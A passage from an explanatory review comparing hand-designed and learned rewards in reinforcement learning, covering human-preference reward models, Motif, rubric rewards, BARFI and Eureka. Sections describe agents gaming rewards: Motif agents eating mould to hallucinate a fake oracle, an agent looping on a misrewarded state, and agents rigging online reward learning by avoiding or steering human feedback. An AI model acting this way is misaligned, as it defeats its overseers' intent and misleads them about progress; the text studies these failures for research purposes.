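The researchers then reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that left meant right and up meant down. The pre-trained policies did badly because they had learned which actions to take under the original controls. The learned reward depended on how the agent's state changed and not on which action caused the change, so it still rewarded reaching the right object, and new agents learned to do so with the reversed controls. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents trained by Q-learning,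 which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly.

This property helps people express preferences, since they usually care about what happens and not about which motor turns. The same penalty for crushed flowers could train a robot with wheels or one with legs. However, new agents also inherit any omissions in the reward.

None of the 2020 tests included a human preference beyond the task score. The network penalised object B, which looks like something forbidden, only because it lowered the lifetime return. If B had been worth 1 point and had upset everyone who saw an agent take it, the same algorithm would have trained agents to take B, just as the meta-gradient trained the delivery robot to go through the flowers.

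### Training a reward on comparisons

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to describe. It isn't obvious how to define a good backflip as a formula over a simulated robot's joint angles, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned a reward from such comparisons. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and for each pair picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers, and the agent trains on the reward the network outputs. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

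The reward model gives each step a number. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P) ]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are 0.5.

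Suppose the gardener watches two clips of the delivery robot. In clip 1 it goes round the flowerbed, and the untrained reward model gives the clip a total, R₁, of 0.2. In clip 2 it drives through the flowerbed, and the total, R₂, is 0.5. The predicted probability that she prefers clip 1 is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 0.43. She does prefer it, so the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.85. The gradient raises R₁ and lowers R₂ by equal amounts, in proportion to the error of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 0.49 and 0.21, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.57. After many such comparisons, the model gives low scores to clips with trampled flowers, although nobody has written a rule about flowers.

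To allow for human mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the model uses 0.9P + 0.05 in place of P. When the model is 99.9% sure about a pair, this correction reduces the loss from a mistaken answer from 6.9 to 3.0.

The comparisons show which clip people prefer, but are a poor guide to how much the difference matters. If people choose the careful clip 90% of the time, the model fits a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the clips' total rewards. If they choose it 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. A mild preference that everyone shares therefore produces a large gap, as if it were a strong preference. The delivery robot's designer needed to know how much delay to accept to protect the flowers, and a two-second clip may show the trampling without showing the late parcel. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this by having their labeller compare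 whole outcomes in which two features traded off.

With about 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robot tasks came close to matching agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than answers a program computed from that reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, human answers were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran each test with human answers only once.

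Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result from videos because they had no formula for scoring it. They also trained a simulated robot to run on one leg and a racing agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. These behaviours are the clearest evidence that a reward can capture human preferences without anyone writing a formula for them.

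### A language model as the judge

Collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive, so Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, instead. Their agent played NetHack, a difficult game in which a character explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages from recorded games and asked which was the better sign of progress, allowing "neither" as an answer. They then trained a reward model on about 500,000 pairs, using a loss like that of Christiano and colleagues.

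*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) classifies Motif's reward as intrinsic and the 2017 method's as extrinsic. This fits how the two are used, because the comparisons defined the backflip task, whereas the model's judgements in Motif supplement a task that already has its own score.

Before giving the reward to the agent, Klissarov and colleagues set it to 0 for every message in the lower half of the ranking, to remove noise. They also divided it by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so even endless repetition adds up to only about 1.2. Without the division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their controls didn't let them pick up. The same rule would have limited the total reward the delivery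 robot could get by repeatedly collecting its exit bonus.

Agents trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The combined reward also worked in tasks that gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon, where agents with the task reward alone never succeeded. In an easier task, reaching the second level, a standard curiosity bonus did better by the end of training. To test whether the judgements mattered, the researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every message, divided in the same way when messages repeated. This agent was not competitive with Motif.

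People could state a preference in the prompt in ordinary language. When the researchers told Llama 2 to favour agents that maximise their gold, the agents collected 106% more gold than those trained using a prompt without this instruction. A request for combat increased kills by 150%, but a request to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

Some preferences seemed to enter the reward without anyone stating them. The player in NetHack starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs, although the prompt didn't mention pets. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to human intuition that the language model had picked up. Llama 2 did rank messages about kicking a kitten near the bottom, but every message in the lower half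 earned 0, so the agent was never penalised for them. The Motif agents also gained no points by killing the pet, and this alone might explain much of the difference. When the prompt asked for combat, the reward model began to favour attacking the pet.

### Two rewards that went wrong together

In NetHack's oracle task, the agent earns a reward for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward plus Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where nobody had reported progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They waited for a yellow mould to appear, then killed and ate it, which made them hallucinate. Hallucination makes nearby monsters look like other characters. The agents stayed close to a monster without attacking it until it looked like the oracle, and the game recorded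 a success.

Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't do this. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. The agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and the task reward led it to use those skills to exploit a flaw in the test.

The test was faulty from the beginning because it accepted anything that looked like the oracle. The task reward probably seemed harmless on its own only because agents trained on it weren't skilled enough to exploit the fault. A designer can't assume that a reward safe with a weak agent will stay safe after an intrinsic reward has made the agent stronger.

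The researchers corrected the test so that success counted only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents still found the real oracle, though less often. In another run, they changed only the prompt's wording, calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. These agents went down the dungeon as intended. The two prompts meant nearly the same thing, and nobody could have predicted from them that only one would produce the trick.

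### Written criteria and a model that checks them

Since 2025, much of the work on training language models has used rubrics, which combine a written rule with a learned detector. A person or a model lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubrics clearly outperformed training on a judge's overall ratings, and did at least as well as training on rewards based on a reference answer. A rubric usually scores a complete answer, but some other systems use a language-model critic to reward individual tokens.

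*RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is the proportion of criteria that the answer passes. Suppose a question about chest pain has four criteria: the answer should tell the reader to call an ambulance, list warning signs, use plain language and stay under 200 words. An answer that fails only the ambulance criterion scores 0.75, and so does one that fails only the length limit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a more general formula that weights each criterion. If the weights are 5, 2, 1 and 1, the two answers score 4/9 and 8/9, which is much more sensible. But the designer must again guess the weights, as with the penalty for trampling flowers.

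*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model from educational testing. The method gives more influence to criteria that separate better answers from worse ones, because a criterion that every answer meets, like an exam question that every student gets right, doesn't help rank them. It scored 1.7 points higher on average than GRPO, a standard training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. On the hardest criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality. Delivering flowers on time and delivering them undamaged are separate qualities, so a rubric that covered both would break this assumption.

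A judge's verdicts are harder to check than the rubric, which anyone can read and dispute. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a fault it calls vacuous credit, in which judges give high scores for a criterion when the answer lacks the required information or action. Suppose a judge always credits answers that mention the ambulance, but also credits 80% of those that don't. Mentioning it then raises the average verdict only from 0.8 to 1, so the model has a fifth of the intended incentive to do so.

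Some criteria are also easier to satisfy than others. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, using expert-curated criteria, and kept the rest for validation. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. To test whether the gains depended on the judge, a different judge graded new answers from the model before and after training. The test was inconclusive because both the judge and the answers had changed.

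Judging every criterion for every answer takes a lot of computing. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a judge based on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Training with this judge raised a model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long. Reducing this computation makes longer rubrics practical, although agreement with a rubric's labels doesn't show that the rubric covers what people want.

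### Errors that are hard to find

With a written penalty, a designer can look up how much reward the robot loses by entering the flowerbed. To find out which events a reward network scores highly, people have to run examples through it. Klissarov and colleagues ranked thousands of messages this way and found that Llama 2 tended to choose longer ones. They also printed some of its reasoning, and in one case it chose a message about a staircase leading up because the staircase suggested a way further down. The choice was reasonable, but a reader who saw only the final reward would not have noticed the mistake in the reasoning. The recurrent network in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture* is even harder to inspect, because the reward for a square depends on everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime.

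A faulty reward model can also make training look successful. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied agents on a small grid, where a program called the "caregiver" rewarded them for reaching a green square. After the caregiver was removed at 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square. Another agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it kept going there by using the predictions as its reward. The network still worked when the grid had five obstacles instead of one, and the method also worked when the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping another player reach a goal.

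The researchers then trained the network on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer goals, because the agent had found a loop that the network mistakenly rewarded. Anyone who monitored only the internal reward would have thought the agent was improving. More data fixed the problem in this experiment. Each doubling of the number of rewards from the caregiver cut the network's prediction error roughly tenfold.

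More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong situations. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The early clips showed poor play, so the reward model had learned only part of what winning requires. They fixed this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions and asked people about the clips on which the predictions differed most. Choosing clips this way made results worse in some tasks, and it can't detect errors that all the models share.

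### An agent that steers what it learns

Asking for feedback throughout training creates another risk, because the agent's actions can affect the answers. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward and pursues it during the same lifetime. Such an agent judges a plan by the reward function it will have at the end. It can therefore score higher by steering its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

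Suppose the delivery robot has no penalty for flowers until it asks the gardener, and it already knows she would set the penalty at 0.5. If it asks, its best option is the long route, for a return of 0.590. If it doesn't ask, it can take the short route and get 0.729, so it never asks.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a safe learning process might have. It is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays as black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose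 to swap the two rewards. Each reward has a 50% chance whether or not it does, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning.

The researchers tested these ideas with a simulated child who asks a parent which career to follow. If the answer is "banker", collecting money is worth 10. If it is "doctor", collecting a stethoscope is worth 1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the father stands closer to the child than the mother does. Before asking, the child treats each career as equally likely to be right. The table compares a standard agent with one that uses a remedy described below, with the mother's answer taken as correct.

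| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Agent with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

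In the first two rows, the agent knows in advance what each parent would say, but its reward changes only when it hears the answer. As a result, it wastes steps on a pointless question in the first row and avoids the question in the second.

The remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. The correct career is then whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The agent no longer gains by avoiding her, and if it already knows what she would say, it can act on that at once. For the delivery robot, the penalty would be whatever the gardener would have named if the robot had asked her at the start. The designer still has to define what counts as asking and who counts as the gardener, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge could be difficult.

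Their warning applies more to some systems in use than to others. In the 2017 method, the policy update treats the current reward model as fixed, so the agent gets no credit for changing future answers. The agent could still learn behaviour that only looks good in a short clip. Motif's reward model stays frozen while the agent trains, so the agent can't steer it, but nobody corrects it when the agent reaches new situations.

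The Pong agents needed continuing feedback, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest that later work look for compromises that are nearly unriggable but still allow some correction.

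## Which does better when hand-designed and learned rewards are compared directly?

In most published comparisons, learned rewards have matched or beaten hand-designed ones at raising the task score. But people also write rewards to express wishes that the task score leaves out, and the comparisons give much less evidence about which kind of reward does that better.

### What a fair comparison needs

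A direct comparison should use each reward to train the same agent with the same settings. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eureka* that the same reward can give very different results when only the learning algorithm's settings change.

A fair comparison also requires similar amounts of tuning for both methods, which LIRPG and plain A2C did not get on the Atari games. Researchers tune hand-written rewards too, though they rarely count this work in their papers. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error.

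The experience used to learn a reward counts toward the total experience a method needs. If learning a reward takes a million practice deliveries and the reward then saves each robot a thousand, it reduces the total number of deliveries only if more than a thousand robots use it.

Controls help show where a gain comes from. When Mohamed and colleagues tested their social rewards, they included an agent whose social formula used no information about other players. If that agent had improved as much as the others, the gain would have come from rescaling its own reward. *RDA* (2026), which describes a language-model agent that designs rewards, compares those rewards with two made by humans. One gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and has the same computing budget as the agent's rewards. The other is the detailed reward that the benchmark's developers wrote.

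Finally, researchers need to measure the human preference separately from the task score. Counting parcels can't show which reward is better for the gardener.

### Evolving a social reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used simulated evolution to find a social reward for Cleanup and Harvest, the games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested inequity aversion. Each agent learned from its own points plus the output of a small neural network:

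u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player. Each number is a running total of that player's rewards, with older rewards counting less. w₁ and w₂ hold five weights each, and the network has 14 adjustable numbers in all.

The agents used gradient descent to learn how to act, while the reward networks changed more slowly. Five of the 50 agents played each 1,000-step episode. From time to time, evolution copied the fitter reward networks and changed some of their parameters by 0.1.

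The researchers tried two arrangements. In one, each agent had its own reward network, whose fitness was that agent's score. In the other, all five players in an episode shared one network, whose fitness was the group's total score. The researchers also varied who played together, either choosing players at random or grouping agents that had recently been about equally cooperative.

| Reward network | Choice of players | Cleanup | Harvest |
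|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similar cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| One per agent | Similar cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One for the group | Random | Level with inequity aversion | Level with inequity aversion |

In the game Harvest, a group scores about 400 when every agent grabs apples as fast as it can. Reward networks that evolved to benefit their own agent did little to raise this score unless cooperative agents played together. A shared reward network raised it even when agents had random partners.

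The shared network therefore tied with the hand-written formula. But Wang and colleagues took the formula's score from the earlier paper and didn't rerun it with their own agents, which they trained with a different system where evolution also adjusted the learning rate. The hand-written formula also relied on a search, since Hughes and colleagues found its weights for envy and guilt by trying a grid of values. In effect, the experiment compared a human formula with two searched weights to a more flexible formula with 14.

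It also leaves unclear why sharing helped, because moving from individual networks to a shared one changed both who used the network and what counted as fitness. A run with individual networks and group fitness could have separated the effects of these two changes.

The researchers expressed the human preference for group welfare by choosing the group's total as the fitness of the shared network. They wrote no rule about cleaning rivers or sparing apples. They also measured equality, which the fitness didn't include. Equality was very high in Harvest, but lower and less stable in Cleanup, even when groups earned a lot. Someone who wanted the players to divide the cleaning fairly would have had to add that to the fitness.

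The evolved network has only 14 numbers, so people can partly interpret it. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended close to 0. The researchers take this to mean that agents could simply find it rewarding when others got apples. In Harvest, the output weights were large and had opposite signs. A network like this can reward moderate eating and discourage greed. For example, if one unit adds the group's recent total and the other subtracts twice any amount above 10, the reward is 5 for a total of 5, 10 for a total of 10, and 5 again for a total of 15.

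### A learned reward for a robot arm

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) compared learned and hand-designed rewards on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In three of the tests, the arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. The target's position varied, and the agent had to find it by trial and error.

The hand-designed reward was dense, meaning it gave the agent feedback at every step. A sparse reward was positive only when the arm succeeded, and was larger the sooner it did. For example, success halfway through an episode earned 0.65.

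The learned reward came from a recurrent network that took the agent's whole history on the task as input. Pappalardo and colleagues treated this network as a second agent whose actions were the rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm made a reward more likely if the first agent did well after receiving it. This avoids the meta-gradient, because the algorithm doesn't have to calculate how a reward changes the policy's parameters, but the resulting signal is noisier.

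Each new agent started with a random policy and learned from only 4,000 steps (eight episodes). Agents with the learned reward succeeded substantially more often than those with the dense reward on all three tasks. Agents with the sparse reward made little or no progress.

The comparison was fair in some respects. All the agents used PPO with the same settings, and the researchers chose only tasks on which the dense reward produced some progress. They ran five random seeds for the hand-designed rewards but only three for the learned one, because of the computation required.

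However, the learned reward depended on the hand-designed one. During meta-training, when the reward network learned, the researchers judged it by the hand-designed dense rewards its agents earned. The network received only sparse rewards as input, both then and in the final test. People had therefore already written a formula for progress on these tasks, and the network learned to train new agents to make that progress more quickly.

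Meta-training also used far more experience than the final test. Each update of the network used 30 agents, each running for 6,000 steps, and training continued until at least 200 updates had passed without appreciable improvement. Those last 200 updates alone took 36 million steps, enough for 9,000 agents to learn for 4,000 steps each. If the dense reward needed 100,000 extra steps per task to match the learned reward, the learned reward would have to be used on 360 tasks to save as many steps as those 200 updates took.

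The tasks would also have to be similar. The learned reward worked as well on new target positions as on the ones used in meta-training. In another experiment, the network was trained on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door and sweeping a puck, and then tested on five new kinds. It still helped new agents improve, but they succeeded much less often than on the familiar kinds.

The researchers also tried learning an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average choice. It did slightly better than the learned reward, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten familiar kinds of task. An advantage function also replaces more of the algorithm than a reward does, since a reward fits into any standard algorithm.

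### Letting an algorithm weight a person's hint

The two routes can also work together. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, had a person write a hint and an algorithm decide how far to trust it. The agent learns from a blended reward:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × hint

The three weights can differ from state to state, so the algorithm can trust the hint in one part of a map and ignore it in another. The method, called BARFI, works as follows:

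1. The agent practises on the plain sum of the task reward and the hint.
2. The algorithm holds the weights fixed and trains the policy on the blended reward until it nearly settles, using stored episodes.
3. The settled policy plays some new episodes, which the algorithm scores on the task reward alone.
4. The algorithm works out how a small change in the weights would have altered the settled policy, and changes them in the direction that raises the task score.
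5. Training resumes from the settled policy with the new weights, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

LIRPG accounts only for a reward's effect on the next policy update, whereas BARFI accounts for its effect on the final policy. BARFI can calculate this effect without retracing every update because the gradient, which drives the updates, is zero once the policy has settled. Suppose a change in the reward's weights changes the gradient by A. The policy then moves until its movement has changed the gradient by −A, returning it to zero. If each unit of movement changes the gradient by H, the policy moves by −A/H. With many parameters, A and H are matrices, and BARFI approximates the equivalent of this division.

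Ignoring the hint is always a possible solution. To favour hints that help, the outer objective also subtracts a multiple of the discount factor used in step 2. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards, so this penalty steers the algorithm towards rewards that teach good behaviour through quick feedback.

Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad hints on two standard problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. The good hint gave 5 points for matching a well-tuned controller's action and −1 for any other action, and the bad hint reversed the signs. In MountainCar, the agent earns 1 point for getting a weak car up a hill by rocking back and forth. The good hint rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, and a less useful one rewarded speed.

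| Use of the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to the task reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simply adding a good hint worked at least as well as BARFI. A learned weight helped mainly when the hint was bad. In a related grid-world test, BARFI had 14 settings and the basic learning algorithm had 4, so the researchers could tune BARFI more, but tuning is unlikely to explain the difference between 475.5 and 9.0.

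The strange results for potentials in CartPole follow from the cancellation described earlier. From any step onwards, the added rewards sum to minus the potential at that step. When the potential depends on the action, the good hint therefore adds a total of −5 for the right action and +1 for the wrong one, while the bad hint adds +5 for the right action. These results don't contradict the original theorem, which covers only potentials that depend on the state.

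The speed hint depends only on the state, yet the agent never reached the top. Gupta and colleagues prove that a potential of this kind leaves the average policy gradient update unchanged. The potentials cancel except for a term that is the same for every action in a given state, so it favours none of them. This term can also make the updates noisier, which happens in their one-step example when a positive potential is more than about twice the typical reward.

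In a grid world that gave 100 points for reaching the goal, the researchers added a misleading 50-point bonus for entering the centre. An agent could collect this bonus repeatedly, as the delivery robot could with its exit bonus. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre rather than just ignore the bonus.

### Weighting the flowerbed penalty

BARFI removes hints that lower the task score, and some of those hints express things people want. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a hint of −0.5 for entering the flowerbed, and the task score still counts only prompt arrival. After discounting, the hint costs the short route 0.45. If the algorithm gives it a weight w, the blended returns are

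Short route: 0.729 − 0.45w

Long route: 0.590

The robot prefers the long route when w is above 0.308. Suppose the robot chooses between the routes using the Boltzmann rule described earlier, at a temperature of 0.1, so that its policy changes smoothly.

| Weight on the penalty | Chance of trampling the flowers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.596 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.632 |
| 0 | 80% | 0.701 |
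| −1 | 99.7% | 0.729 |

The task score rises every time the penalty's weight falls, so the algorithm would keep reducing the weight. If nothing stopped it at 0, the weight would become negative and the algorithm would reward the robot for trampling the flowers, much as it reversed the centre bonus.

One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments resembles this example. A simulated robot, HalfCheetah, earned its task reward for moving forward, and the hint was a penalty for using force in its joints. When the researchers made the penalty four times larger, agents that added it to the task reward failed to learn, while agents using BARFI still made progress. That is a success if the larger penalty was a mistake. But if the designer had deliberately chosen it to get gentle movement, even if it made the robot slower, using BARFI would have overridden that choice.

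As with LIRPG, the designer can fix this by including the flowers in the score used to evaluate the weights. If trampling also subtracts 0.5 from that score, the average is 0.577 at a weight of 1 and 0.341 at a weight of 0, so BARFI keeps the penalty. The designer could also keep the penalty outside the part of the reward that the algorithm can adjust.

Other methods that adjust human hints have the same limitation, since they judge whether a hint is useful or harmful by the primary reward. Bahrpeyma describes a 2020 method that learned weights for shaping rewards and could exploit useful rewards, ignore harmful ones and make some unhelpful ones useful. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) uses a teacher agent that changes the weights on a robot's auxiliary rewards as the robot learns.

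MBRD, the 2022 method that learns weights for events people have listed, did better than two hand-designed alternatives, potential-based shaping and a bonus for rare events, in all five of Wang and colleagues' test environments. In one environment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for fighting a monster with a weapon but nothing for picking the weapon up. MBRD learned to reward picking it up. The researchers suggest that human comments could serve as the extrinsic reward, which would let people's wishes directly influence the weights.

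### Rewards written as code

A language model can write the reward as a program, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) calls reward as code. The model gets a description of the goal and information about the environment, and the agent trains on the program's output. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a program written from a description alone often misses what the description meant. In Eureka, an agent trains on each program, and the model uses the results to write the next one.

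Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short task description and the source code of a simulated environment. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and the researchers trained an agent on each one and scored the agents with a separate fitness function. They then gave GPT-4 the best program, with a summary of how the values of its terms and its agent's score had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. They ran five independent searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 programs per task.

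The researchers compared Eureka's best programs with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In the detailed results, it did at least as well as the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of the 20 in another. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure seems to include ties.

All the final agents used PPO settings that other people had tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka could choose among 400 programs using the same fitness function that measured its success. The experts may also have tried many versions, but nobody recorded how many, or whether they were trying to maximise that exact score.

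For nine of the tasks, the researchers reported a normalised score:

(Eureka − sparse reward) / |human reward − sparse reward|

If agents score 2 with the sparse reward, 6 with the human reward and 8 with Eureka's, the result is 1.5. If they score only 2.5 with the human reward, the same Eureka score gives 12. A few tasks on which the human reward barely helps can therefore dominate the average, so we can infer little about a typical task from the reported average improvement of 52%.

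*Text2Touch* (2025) compared human-designed and generated rewards for a robot hand that turns objects by touch. In simulation, the generated rewards did better than the human-designed one. They also used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code, which makes them easier to check.

Eureka can also revise a reward in response to people's written comments on the agent's behaviour. A gardener could complain about the flowers without giving a formula, and GPT-4 could add a penalty. But if the next round of the search scored programs only by how promptly the agent arrived, it would tend to discard those with the penalty.

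### Where each method gets its preferences

None of the studies of evolved rewards, MetaWorld or BARFI asked people which agent they preferred, so the last column of the table is mostly inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | What people supply | What the method optimises | Can people read the reward? | If the task score omits a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula and its weights | Nothing, since the formula stays fixed | Yes | The agent still learns it if the formula includes it with enough weight |
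| Potential-based shaping | A potential for each state | Nothing, since the potential stays fixed | Yes | It can't change which policy is best |
| LIRPG | A task score | The task score after one update | Only by testing examples | The reward works against it wherever it lowers the score |
| Evolved social reward | A group score and a list of social features | The group score | Partly | Evolution has no reason to protect it |
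| Learned MetaWorld reward | Dense rewards for the training tasks | Dense rewards earned while agents learn | Only by testing examples | The reward lacks it if the dense rewards do |
| BARFI | A hint and a task score | The task score once the policy settles | Largely, through the weight on the hint in each state | The hint loses weight or changes sign if it lowers the score |
| Reward code from a search | A task description and a task score | The task score of trained agents | Yes | The search tends to drop it, but a reader can put it back |
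| Reward model | Judgements of behaviour | Agreement with the judgements | Only by testing examples | The model can still learn it from the judgements |

Only the hand-written reward and the reward model can reliably carry a wish that is missing from the task score.

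## What does a random-reward baseline show?

An agent trained with an added reward may improve because of the behaviour the reward encourages, or because almost any extra reward would have changed how it learned. A random-reward baseline helps separate these explanations. Researchers replace the added reward with random numbers of about the same size and frequency, keep everything else the same and train the agent again. If the agent improves as much, its gain did not depend on the content of the original reward.

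### Effects that don't depend on content

An uninformative reward can change exploration, because a run of low rewards may lead an agent to try something other than its usual behavior. It can also change the size of the agent's updates. A policy gradient step is proportional to the return, so larger rewards can act like a higher learning rate. If the added reward is positive on average, the agent also has an incentive to make episodes last longer, as it does with a live bonus.

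To measure these effects, researchers also need to train a plain agent with no added reward. Suppose the plain agent succeeds 40% of the time, an agent with a random reward 55% and an agent with the real reward 70%. If the effects are additive, half of the 30-point gain comes from having an extra reward and half from its content. But if the agent with the random reward succeeds only 25% of the time, the random reward has hurt performance, and the real reward's 45-point lead over it overstates the benefit of the content. Random rewards can also help, as when some language models improved at mathematics after training on them.

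A reward can beat random numbers without encouraging anything people want. LIRPG learns to reward the delivery robot for driving through the flowerbed. That reward would pass the test because it would get the robot onto the short route faster than random numbers would, but the gardener would object to it. If a hand-designed reward and a learned one both beat random numbers, researchers still have to compare them under the same conditions to find out which is better.

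### Ways of making a reward random

Researchers can randomise a reward in several ways, and each leaves different features of the real reward in place.

| Random reward | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at each step | The average and spread, if researchers match them | Any link between the reward and the agent's behaviour |
| Random assignment at the real reward's rate | How often rewards arrive and how large they are | The choice of which steps earn them |
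| Real rewards shuffled within each episode | Every value, and the undiscounted total for each episode | The link between a reward and a particular step |
| Real rewards shuffled between episodes | Every value | The link to a particular step or episode |
| Fixed random function of the state | A stable pattern that the agent can learn to pursue | Any reason for one state to earn more than another |

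The fixed function can be a neural network with random weights. It gives the same state the same reward every time, so the agent can learn to seek out whichever states happen to get high rewards.

Some methods use random networks but don't give random rewards. In random network distillation (RND), a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The agent's reward is the prediction error. The error is usually large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on them, so the reward depends on what the agent has already seen. Other curiosity methods use a random network to extract features from an image and then reward the agent for failing to predict those features. Both kinds of reward carry information about novelty, so replacing a designer's reward with RND compares one informative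 reward with another.

### Random rewards in the flowerbed

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the delivery robot gains or loses 0.5 on each move. The gains and losses average zero, so the expected return is still 0.729 for the short route through the flowers and 0.590 for the long route around them. The best policy doesn't change, but it becomes harder to find. The return from one trip by the short route now has a standard deviation of 0.87, about six times the gap between the routes. Without the noise, one trip by each route would be enough to compare them, but with it the robot would need about 350 trips by each before the gap was twice its standard error.

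If the random reward averages c per move instead of zero, reaching the goal in n moves is worth

10c + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 9c)

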